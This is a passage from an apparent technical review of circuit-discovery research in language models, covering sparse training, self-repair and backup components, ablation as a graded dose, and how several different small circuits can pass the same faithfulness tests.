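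A graph of active features also leaves out inactive features that affect the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chat model, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that other features switch off when the model recognises a name. The model answers partly because these features are off, but the graph doesn't show them. The contribution scores for image classifiers left out inactive features in much the same way.

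### Training a model to have small circuits

All these circuits come from models trained in the ordinary way, which improves predictions but doesn't push the model to keep the parts it uses for each task separate. A circuit may therefore be large because of how the model learned, not because the task is hard. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with their weight-sparse transformers.

After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, tightening the limit gradually during the first half of training. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that reached a given loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right continuation. A node is a single neuron, attention channel, or place where a layer reads from or writes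 to the running sum. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well, so the size of a circuit doesn't depend on the task alone. Part of this difference comes from how edges were counted. The mask selects nodes, and every nonzero weight between the selected nodes counts as an edge. In an ordinary model, ten neurons that feed ten others therefore have 100 edges, even if only a few matter. Removing edges directly would probably shrink the ordinary model's circuits more than the sparse model's, and the team agrees that it would be the better method.

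The 12-node circuit for closing a string is simple enough to describe in full. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects the mark, and the other detects whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit's parts have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

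A circuit for closing nested lists gave the most convincing evidence. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and closes two lists at once if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and that a stray bracket in a comment would raise it. Both changes caused errors in the complete model, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is harder to get by luck than a good faithfulness score on familiar ones.

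The published size of that circuit, 7 nodes and 4 edges, leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that the researchers considered redundant. To remove these components, they had to scale up other signals by hand. One of the omitted attention layers largely repeated the signal of the layer before it, so even this model had learned some redundancy.

Gao and colleagues adjusted the scale and offset of the final logits after pruning, which made the keep-only tests easier to pass. However, they replaced removed nodes with averages from general Python code, which is more demanding than using averages from the task's own prompts. They would still prefer a stricter standard, under which an irrelevant node could take any value it has in ordinary text without hurting performance, but this was much harder to satisfy in early trials.

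A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability, mainly because current chips process scattered weights inefficiently. With a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero shrinks the circuits but worsens the predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the team struggled to keep circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models. They have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations, and could use the sparse model to steer the ordinary one on two tasks.

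### Making attention sparse after training

It is much cheaper to start from a finished model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added an on/off gate to every link through which one token position reads from another in an attention head. The gate for positions i and j is open with probability

σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where q and k are the query and key that the head already computes, and σ turns their product into a number between 0 and 1. They then continued training to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a target close to the original. If the loss is under the target, training puts more pressure on the gates. If it is over, the pressure eases.

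In GPT-2, only 0.22% of these links stayed open on average, far fewer than one per token in each head. The target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 before, which makes perplexity about 2% higher. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, 0.44% stayed open and perplexity was about 4% higher.

The researchers then ranked heads by how much replacing each one alone changed the logit difference, and counted how many they had to keep to recover 90% of the logit difference. To copy a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Across all the tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

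The much wider range for edges makes sense because the training penalised links between positions but did not directly penalise the number of heads. A closed gate passes nothing on, so most of the links that could be counted before are gone. The reduction in heads is therefore more informative, and it is modest on some tasks. The figure of 61 heads may also overstate how many the original model needed, because ranking heads one at a time works badly when they depend on each other.

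Attribution graphs also became simpler. The sparse GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of a typical edge between two features. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the signal from "large" to "small", compared with more than 40 in the original.

Draye and colleagues show that a model can predict almost as well with very few attention links, and they conclude that much of attention's computation is redundant. But the weights changed during the extra training, as they did when Jang and colleagues pruned LLaMA, so the original model may have relied on many links that the new version learned to do without.

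### Splitting weights into sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for sparse connections in the weights of a trained model. They approximate each weight matrix W as a product AB, where most entries of both A and B are zero. This creates a row of new units between A and B, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. An experimenter can score and remove these units just as they would neurons.

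For single matrices in models from GPT-2 to Qwen3.5-27B, circuits made of these units generally passed both the keep-only and knock-out tests with fewer edges than circuits from two kinds of trained replacement. The method also used less than 1% of the training data. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small raised the loss to 3.90 because the approximation errors built up. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44.

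Yan and colleagues compared this version with a weight-sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. On two of four tasks, including the Mary-and-John task, knocking out the weight-sparse model's circuits had almost no effect or improved performance. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' findings, but Yan and colleagues' model was much less sparse than Gao's, with about a third of its weights nonzero, and had no limit on active neurons. They also chose circuits by estimated effect instead of training a mask.

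Any matrix can also be factorised exactly into matrices A and B that are full of nonzero entries. In their most useful control, the team tried two such factorisations on a GPT-2 matrix. Both reproduced its computation perfectly, but their circuits needed more edges than the sparse version to reach the same scores on the same tasks.

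## Backup components and counterweights

Circuit searches usually rank a component by how far the output would fall without it. A small fall doesn't show that the component was unimportant, because the rest of the network can respond to the removal in ways that make up for the loss.

Comparing two measurements of the same component makes the problem visible. The direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the answer's logit, with every other output held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when an experimenter removes the component and lets everything later react. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removal also deprives later components of an input. In language models it is often smaller. Rushing and Nanda call the gap self-repair:

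self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

In the Mary-and-John circuit, three attention heads called "name movers" do most of the final step, which is to attend to the right name and copy it to the end of the sentence. To check whether they had missed any similar heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the name. The team called the eight most influential of these backup name movers. Four closely resembled the original three, while the others normally attended to both names equally or favoured the wrong one.

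They also found two heads, which they called negative name movers, that lower the correct name's logit in the intact model. They speculated that these heads hedge the prediction, which would reduce the penalty when the model is wrong.

The backups led Wang and colleagues to a stricter test than keep-only. They removed the same heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compared the average logit differences F that remained:

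incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the gap should be small for every choice of K. The 26-head circuit, which includes eight backups, did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst K found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was still missing something the model uses.

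Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion weights that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared every later layer's direct effect before and after the replacement.

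"The Hydra Effect" takes its name from the mythical monster that regrows its heads. In its examples, after a layer was removed, a later attention layer added more to the answer's logit than before. Some late MLPs that had been pushing the top answer down also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers accounted for more of the response after early removals, while after removals at layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from the MLPs' weaker suppression of the answer.

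Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work had studied whole layers on factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and very uneven. For some heads, the direct effect on a token gave almost no information about the total effect. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

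Part of this self-repair came from rescaling by the normalisation layers, and part came from neurons that oppose an earlier signal. Suppose component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7x. Removing P also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This counts as self-repair of 0.7x, even though no other component has taken over P's function.

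On more than 40% of the tokens where a head in Llama-7B mattered most, a single neuron in the last MLP compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons that compensated varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery can still work when self-repair is partial, because components vary so widely in importance that even a large reduction in one component's measured effect usually won't change whether it belongs in the circuit. This is a fair argument for the main components, but it doesn't help with borderline ones or with a component whose loss the network compensates for completely.

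### Removing parts and restoring them

Whether a one-at-a-time test finds a component depends on how its signal combines with others and on whether the experimenter starts from an intact or a disabled network. Suppose again that A and B feed a component that can raise a logit by 4. The experimenter can start with both on and remove A, or start with both off and restore A:

| Arrangement | Loss from removing A | Gain from restoring A |
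|---|---|---|
| OR: either input is enough | 0 | 4 |
| AND: both inputs are necessary | 4 | 0 |
| ADDER: each input adds 2 | 2 | 2 |

Removing only component A doesn't reveal an OR arrangement, because component B can still produce the output by itself. Restoring only A doesn't reveal an AND arrangement, which needs both components. The ADDER is the only arrangement that both tests detect.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this difference to sort a circuit's edges in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They ran each search twice, once removing signals from the original prompt's run and once restoring them to a corrupted prompt's run. They labelled an edge AND if only the removal search found it, OR if only the restoration search found it, and ADDER if both did.

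Their analysis explains why searches for small, faithful circuits tend to leave out copies. The smallest circuit that reproduces the output needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR group. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the output needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND group.

ACDC keeps one copy of a duplicated signal, but Chen and colleagues conclude that attribution patching and other methods that estimate every edge's effect in the intact network miss OR edges altogether.

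The AND, ADDER and OR labels were checked in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more. Removing one OR edge had little effect. The method partly guarantees this, because an edge with a large removal effect would have entered the removal circuit and lost the OR label. The labels also depend on the two circuits being about the same size. If one is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the other lacks, and the method will mislabel them as AND or OR.

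Restoring components one at a time finds copies that are already active in the intact run, but it can miss a backup that responds only when another component is lost. Restoration inserts the activation that a component had in the intact run. If a backup was inactive in that run because the main component was working, restoring its activation has no effect.

### Searching for backups after a removal

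*Conditional Co-Ablation* tackles quiet backups by measuring every candidate twice. The researcher first chooses a primary set, such as the three name movers. The method then removes a candidate head from the intact model and records how much the predictions change. It repeats the measurement in a model that has already lost the primary set. The score is the growth in the candidate's effect:

score = size of effect without the primary set − size of effect in the intact model

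The size is a weighted average of squared changes in all the logits. Likely tokens get more weight, and a shift shared by every logit adds nothing. A head that has no effect in either condition scores zero. So does a head that matters equally in both, because the subtraction removes the importance it already had.

The paper proves that some such comparison is necessary. A perfectly quiet backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, slope and removal effect in the intact model, so no score based only on those measurements can distinguish them.

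GPT-2 small was a good test because Wang and colleagues had already listed its backups. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. Removing them along with the eight backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each component alone.

When the method ranked the other 141 heads, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Measuring the same kind of effect only after the removal gave 75.8%, so most of the improvement came from comparing the two conditions.

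The ranking's average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was 0.557, so a researcher working down the list would still meet quite a few heads other than the eight backups. A simpler score, which measured how much more each head favoured the right name, did slightly better, with 97.1%. But it requires knowing the answer in advance, and it closely resembles the way Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups.

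The strongest control removed other sets of three heads instead of the name movers. The researchers chose 16 sets from 5,000 random ones to match the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the predictions. Removing these sets gave a score of only 40%, which is no better than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to any disturbance of that size.

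Removing the name movers while holding the selected heads at their original outputs made the logit difference fall sharply, so changes in those heads account for much of the compensation. Adding the heads to an incomplete version of the circuit lowered its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, leaving about half of the gap unexplained.

Completing circuits in this way also beat adding random heads in all eight other models tested, but those models have no established list of backups to check the results against. The method also depends on the researcher's choice of primary set, since researchers can use it to find what compensates for a known part but not to decide which part to start with.

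### Every removal as a dose

An experiment that compares only "present" with "removed" can't show the shape of the response between those two points. A later component might stay at its usual level until the signal is nearly gone and then switch on, or it might respond in proportion to the reduction all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) tests this by changing a signal in steps.

Four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The researchers measured the verdict as the average logit of words such as "true" minus that of words such as "false", and reversed the subtraction for false statements.

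In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons with a strong influence on the verdict. Suppose that a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with m halfway between. The dose λ of any replacement value v is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the activation from the opposite statement. Suppose the neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement, the usual replacements land here:

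| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Average over a dataset | 5 | +0.5 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 4 | 0 |
| Value from an unrelated prompt | 3 | −0.5 |
| Value from the false partner | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Here, zero ablation reverses the signal and doubles it. On the false statement, setting the neuron to zero has a dose of +2, so it doubles the signal without reversing it. These are two very different experiments, even though an experimenter might think of both as removing the neuron.

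Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for every pair. If the two activations were 4.1 and 3.9, the dataset average of 5 would have a dose of +10 on the true statement, because the formula divides by the small difference between them. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which prompt supplies the value. Under both methods, the dose therefore depends on the data and varies from one input to the next.

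Giving the core neurons their values from the opposite statement reduced the verdict measure by 52.7% to 56.6%, depending on the model. In Llama, which has a single core neuron, it fell from 7.78 to 3.67. That is a large drop for one neuron, but the intervention reversed the neuron's signal rather than just removing it. If the verdict changes roughly in proportion to the dose, neutralising the core would reduce the measure by about half as much, or 26% to 28%.

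### A straight-line response

The researchers then measured how later units contribute to the verdict at each dose. A unit is a neuron or another fixed direction in which a head or MLP writes. They held the core at the chosen dose and replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, taken from a run in which the core received the mirror-image dose. The resulting drop in the verdict is the unit's contribution, which is negative if the unit opposes the verdict.

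Between doses of −1 and +1, the contributions were close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ is the unit's coupling to the core, and "own" is its contribution when the core carries no true-or-false signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, the unit contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it opposes the verdict. It contributes +1 at a dose of 0 and +4 at a dose of −1. The slope is −3 throughout, but someone who compared only the intact model with a dose of 0 would see the unit's contribution rise by 3 and might conclude that a backup had switched on.

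The paper calls a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Of the 81 units tested downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

To test the line, the researchers fitted it at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the results at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range, and the line explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in most of these units, but weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, since any gentle curve through the three fitted points would predict the intermediate doses fairly well. The response levelled off beyond −1.

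Units whose input weights aligned with the core neuron's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This supports the claim that the coupling exists before any intervention. However, the same alignment predicted the units' contributions in the intact model about as well, so it doesn't specifically predict compensation.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases the researchers checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%. The two figures may not conflict, because removing a head usually shrinks the running sum, while swapping one realistic activation for another does not necessarily do so.

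### Recruited or released?

On this evidence, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that apparent self-repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes recruitment, in which a dormant component becomes important after a loss. The accounts differ less than their language suggests, because a unit can be dormant by the usual test and also follow the straight-line law. For example, if own is 2 and γ is −2, the unit contributes exactly 0 in the intact model and 2 at a dose of 0.

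The paper counts such a unit as a counterweight because its slope is negative, although the unit doesn't oppose the answer in the intact model. The law is therefore strong evidence that many responses are gradual, but it doesn't show that every backup opposed the answer in the intact model.

The Mary-and-John task gives the most direct comparison. Of the ten heads that the dose experiment could reach in GPT-2 small, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. That fits a gradual release and fits poorly with the view that backups stay off until a failure, but it leaves three heads unexplained. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compares only two conditions, so its results can't show whether the response is gradual or sudden. Both would produce the same score if they reached the same level.

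Apart from the GPT-2 test, the dose experiments are also limited to one task and one position in the text, where the model gives its verdict. The researchers chose units whose outputs favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the network as a whole. They acknowledge that the results might differ for longer generated answers.

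Opposition between layers also seems common in undisturbed models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the running sum on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, a layer's addition tended to partly oppose that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated). Layers further apart showed no opposition on average.

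They then scaled one layer's output between zero and twice its normal strength before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition rose and fell almost in proportion to that strength. When they removed the output completely, some layers, especially early ones, began to write in the missing direction. This looks much like the change from opposition to support in the dose experiments.

The resemblance is limited because Patrawala and colleagues measured the direction of a layer's whole output, most of which may have nothing to do with the predicted word. They also found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model where Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads. So this layer-by-layer correction can't be the general explanation for self-repair, though it makes standing opposition more plausible in the other model families.

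### How far the redundancy goes

One way to measure overlap is to divide the effect of removing several components together by the sum of their separate effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, did this for Geneformer, a transformer that takes the activity of a cell's genes as input. The experiment removed sparse-autoencoder features and measured how this changed features in a later layer. The ratio, which is 1.0 for a single feature by definition, averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three.

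Ratios below 1 suggest that the removals damage the same downstream signals, not that one feature backs up another. Kendiukhov interprets the falling ratio as redundancy that deepens as more features are removed. The features' effects certainly overlap, but backups would raise the ratio. In an OR arrangement, only the joint removal does any damage, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects. This is why the name movers and their backups had a ratio of 1.9. In an AND arrangement, either removal causes the full loss of 4, and so does removing both, which gives a ratio of 4/8 = 0.5.

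Overlap between pairs is more than enough to explain the fall from 0.74 to 0.59. If each feature alone has an effect of 1, a pair has an effect of 1.48, so the overlap is 0.52. Subtracting that overlap for each of the three pairs in a trio would leave an effect of 1.44, which is 0.48 of the sum of the separate effects and lower than the measured 0.59. The experiment covered only eight groups of three, and the one group that mixed biological pathways overlapped about as much as the others.

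How redundant a feature looks can also depend partly on how researchers trained the autoencoder. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to a single word or its variants. On average, deletion lowered that word's logit in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and autoencoder. But with the LlamaScope family of autoencoders, the word stayed within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time. Features from two other families were harder to replace.

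Some behaviours seem to have little backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for circuits that determine whether a model predicts a person or a thing next. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" suggests a thing. They compared the average logits of about 450 nouns of each kind in four language models.

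The circuits that recovered 85% of the preference were fairly large, with 1.7% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and about 7–13% in the other models. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges left less than 10% of the preference in every model, while removing other sets of 20 edges reduced it much less. Punzo and colleagues then repeated the search, once without a small core of edges and once without the full circuit, and found no strong replacement either time.

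This is better evidence against a backup than a single large drop would be, because the second search tested for one directly. It still doesn't rule out weak compensation spread over many edges. The location of the cut probably matters too. One of the highest-ranked edges carries the input to the first MLP, and the distinction between the two kinds of verb is already present there. If later components all depend on that information, none of them can replace it. A name mover comes much later in the network, and other heads can still read the names at that point.

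### Telling the cases apart

Copies, backups and counterweights can all make a logit drop look too small, but further measurements can distinguish them. In this example, component A adds 4 to a logit. The copy feeds the same later component as A, and that later component needs only one of the two inputs. The backup and the counterweight write directly to the logit.

| What B is | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | B's signal, before and after removing A |
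|---|---|---|---|---|
| An active copy | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4, then 4 |
| A quiet backup | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0, then 4 |
| A counterweight to 70% of A | 1.2 | −2.8 | 1.2 | −2.8, then 0 |

An experimenter can detect a copy or a backup by removing both components, and can tell which one B is by recording its signal. If B is a counterweight, removing it alone raises the logit.

Counterweights can also keep a threshold sweep flat. If a strict circuit contains A and a looser threshold adds A's counterweight, the logit drop stays at 1.2, even though the counterweight has a large effect on the logit in the intact model.

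A large drop is still good evidence that the removed part mattered, if the replacement value didn't cause the damage. A small drop gives only a rough idea of what the part contributed. If the network compensates for 70% of a loss, as in the middle layers that McGrath and colleagues studied, a drop of 1 corresponds to a direct loss of about 3.3. But researchers can't multiply every drop by 3.3, because the compensation varies too much between heads and between tokens.

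## Different small circuits that pass the same test

If a network carries a signal along two routes, a circuit needs only one of them to pass the keep-only test. Two searches can therefore return different circuits with equally good scores. Researchers usually measure how similar two circuits are by their intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index:

IoU = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in at least one

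Identical circuits have an IoU of 100%. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or 33%.

If a network has two copies of a signal, A and B, the circuits {A} and {B} both pass the test, and their IoU, counted over components, is 0. If A and B both read from a component s, the circuits become {s, A} and {s, B}, with an IoU of 33%. A chain of ten steps, with two interchangeable components at each, gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 circuits of ten components, and two picked at random typically share about five. The copies don't have to be exact, because a test with some tolerance also accepts circuits whose outputs are close enough.

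### Searching for circuits that don't overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for dissimilar circuits. Their search gives every edge an adjustable probability of staying in the circuit. It rewards correct answers, penalises the number of edges, and also rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

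overlap penalty = sum of the new probabilities of the first circuit's edges / number of edges in the model

In GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits for the Mary-and-John task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each just under 4% of the total. With every other edge set to zero, both circuits favoured the right name on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, an intersection over union (IoU) of 4.1%, though two random sets of those sizes would share about half as many (46). On eight other test sets, covering grammar and Python documentation, pairs of circuits had IoUs of 5–11% and accuracies of 91–100%.

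When the team removed the penalty and changed only the random seed, the IoUs were still just 18–26%, so the penalty isn't the only source of these differences. The circuits differ more in their wiring than in their components. The two Mary-and-John circuits had a component-level IoU of 64%, but each contained about 70% of all components, so chance alone would give about 54%.

The test was also lenient, because a circuit only had to make the right name more probable than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues tried a second search method, Edge Pruning, with two different targets. The lowest IoU between two circuits was 6% when the target was only the right choice of name, and 34% when it was matching the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The test's leniency therefore explains much of why circuits with such different edges can pass.

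### Are these circuits independent?

Chen and colleagues argue that the circuits are alternative mechanisms, all active in the ordinary model, rather than backups that become active after damage. A keep-only test can't establish this, because even neurons that were inactive in the ordinary model can reproduce an output once other parts are removed.

The knock-out results are also evidence against independent copies. Removing the first Mary-and-John circuit cut accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though it removed only 96 of the second circuit's edges and the second circuit works perfectly alone. Either the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit, or the few shared edges matter a great deal.

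There is some evidence that these circuits share a small set of important edges. In 20 searches with the overlap penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, whereas random circuits of the same sizes would almost certainly have none in common. Those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy. Three of them, which form a single chain from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7%. Removing those three from the intact model lowered its accuracy from 100% to 31%.

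That head is one of the two negative name movers from the original Mary-and-John study, heads that lower the logits of the names they attend to. The three-edge circuit keeps only the head's value input, so the head presumably attends equally to every position. It would then lower the repeated name's logit about twice as much as the other name's, which is enough to favour the other name, the right answer. If so, the circuit relies on a shortcut created by the test and is little evidence of how the intact model solves the task.

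Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no component is indispensable. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The first result is odd for a chain, because cutting one link should already stop the signal. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They found sparse, accurate circuits without these edges only after splitting the task by the order of the names. For the task as usually defined, then, the three edges together look close to indispensable, at least with zero as the replacement value.

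They also argue mathematically that such circuits should exist. If the contributions of edges add up, and there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, some circuits must produce nearly the same output. For example, there are about 30 million ways to choose 10 edges from 30. If the output is a single number with 1,000 distinguishable levels, at least 30,000 of those circuits must produce the same level.

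The counting argument works much less well for a demanding test, because every extra prompt or logit multiplies the number of possible outputs. The proof treats GPT-2 small as having 156 removable parts, which gives at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. If a test measures 23 numbers and each can take 100 values, there are 10⁴⁶ possible outputs, which is more than the number of circuits. The counting also shows only that two circuits match each other, and the proof assumes that they match the full model.

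### Whole families of minimal circuits

A search for the smallest circuit will miss slightly larger ones that also have no unnecessary parts. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* with a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both its disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. The power supply failure is the smallest sufficient cause, but the failure of both disks is also a minimal cause, because neither disk's failure is enough alone. An engineer who wants to prevent outages needs to know all the minimal causes.

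One method trains a model to propose many sets of parts at once, and a test accepts or rejects each set. The method assumes that any set containing a passing set also passes. It rewards each accepted proposal for the larger sets that contain it but no other accepted proposal. A proposal that only adds parts to another accepted one therefore gets no reward, but a new minimal set is rewarded even if it is bigger than those already found. On logic problems with 16 to 19 known minimal sets, the method found about 12 on average, while standard reinforcement learning with a size penalty found about one.

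Tsui and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 476 heads and MLPs, on ten MMLU subjects. They replaced the activation of every component outside a proposed circuit with its activation on another prompt from the same subject. A circuit passed if the KL divergence from the original model was less than 20% of the divergence when every component was replaced. The table shows the families of circuits they found for three subjects.

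| Circuits found | Median components per circuit | Components used in at least one | Components used in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

In the first family, a typical circuit uses 12% of the model's components, and a component used in at least one of the 14 circuits appears in only about four of them on average. The test compares probabilities for every possible next token, which makes it stricter than a choice between two names, but many different circuits still pass it.

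However, "minimal" here means only that removing any one component makes the circuit fail, which the team checked. Removing two components together might still leave a circuit that passes, because in a real network a larger circuit can fail where a smaller one inside it passes. For example, if two components cancel each other's effects, removing either one could change the output, while removing both could leave it unchanged.

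### Different edges, same computation?

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In their copying task, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should predict the target. They tested five conditions, drawing the words from each of four frequency bands in the training data and from a mixture of all four. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits, one for each combination of five Pythia models, five conditions and three samples of words per condition.

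The circuits looked somewhat specialised by word frequency, but in the largest model most of the variation between them was present even within a frequency band. Two circuits for the same band had an average IoU of only 38.5%, against 36.6% for circuits from different bands.

Each circuit was then tested on the other frequency bands. In the four larger models, average accuracy was 88–96% on a circuit's own band and 86–95% on the others. Circuits from different samples of the same band were just as interchangeable, even though in the largest model only 21–27% of their edges appeared in all three circuits. However, the largest model's circuits for frequent words reached only 72% on rarer words, while its larger circuits for rare words reached 92% on more frequent ones.

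A common core also accounts for most of the performance if it isn't defined too strictly. Edges found in all five conditions gave only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model, but edges found in at least three of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in each of the four larger models. This would be expected if searches choose among interchangeable routes. The computation needs one of those routes, but different searches can pick different ones, so keeping only the edges found every time can leave all of them out.

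Two other tests are less convincing. The researchers added the edges "specific" to one band to the common core, and these edges helped other bands 81–97% as much as their own. But the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so these edges apparently include many that several bands share. The researchers also swapped the model's internal state at the final position between prompts from different bands, and the answer followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time in the larger models. They report this for the layer where the swap worked best, often one of the last, where the state may already contain the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the model reached the answer in the same way across bands.

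The best support comes from a control experiment on models known to use two different mechanisms. The team trained small transformers in which the first token determines whether the model copies a word from the prompt or looks up a memorised answer. They kept six models in which separate ablations showed that the two rules rely on different parts. Circuits for the same rule had an IoU of 79% and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an IoU of 21%, and accuracy fell to 58% when the team tested them on the other rule. The procedure can therefore detect two distinct mechanisms, at least in a small model built for the purpose.

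Bayat Makou et al. and Chen et al. agree that one search doesn't identify a unique list of edges, but they disagree about what the alternatives represent. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since two routes that carry the same signal to the same place could count as one mechanism or two. Whether the routes do carry the same signal is an empirical question that can't be settled by measuring edge overlap.

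Several circuits can pass the same test, but the choice of edges still matters. Every ACDC circuit in the study outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size. At the same sizes as the ACDC circuits, circuits from EAP-IG, which estimates all edge effects at once, recovered 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover half of the accuracy. Because it ranks edges separately, it can keep parts of several routes without completing any of them.

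This evidence gives strong reason not to call a published circuit *the* circuit for a task, treat its edge count as a fact about the model, or conclude that a component is unused because one search left it out. The same studies support the claim that some small circuit is sufficient, since they contain dozens of examples.

### How the choice of prompts changes the circuit

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variation. Circuit discovery gives different circuits for new samples of similar prompts, and also when the prompts are reworded. A single circuit also gets very different scores on different prompts.

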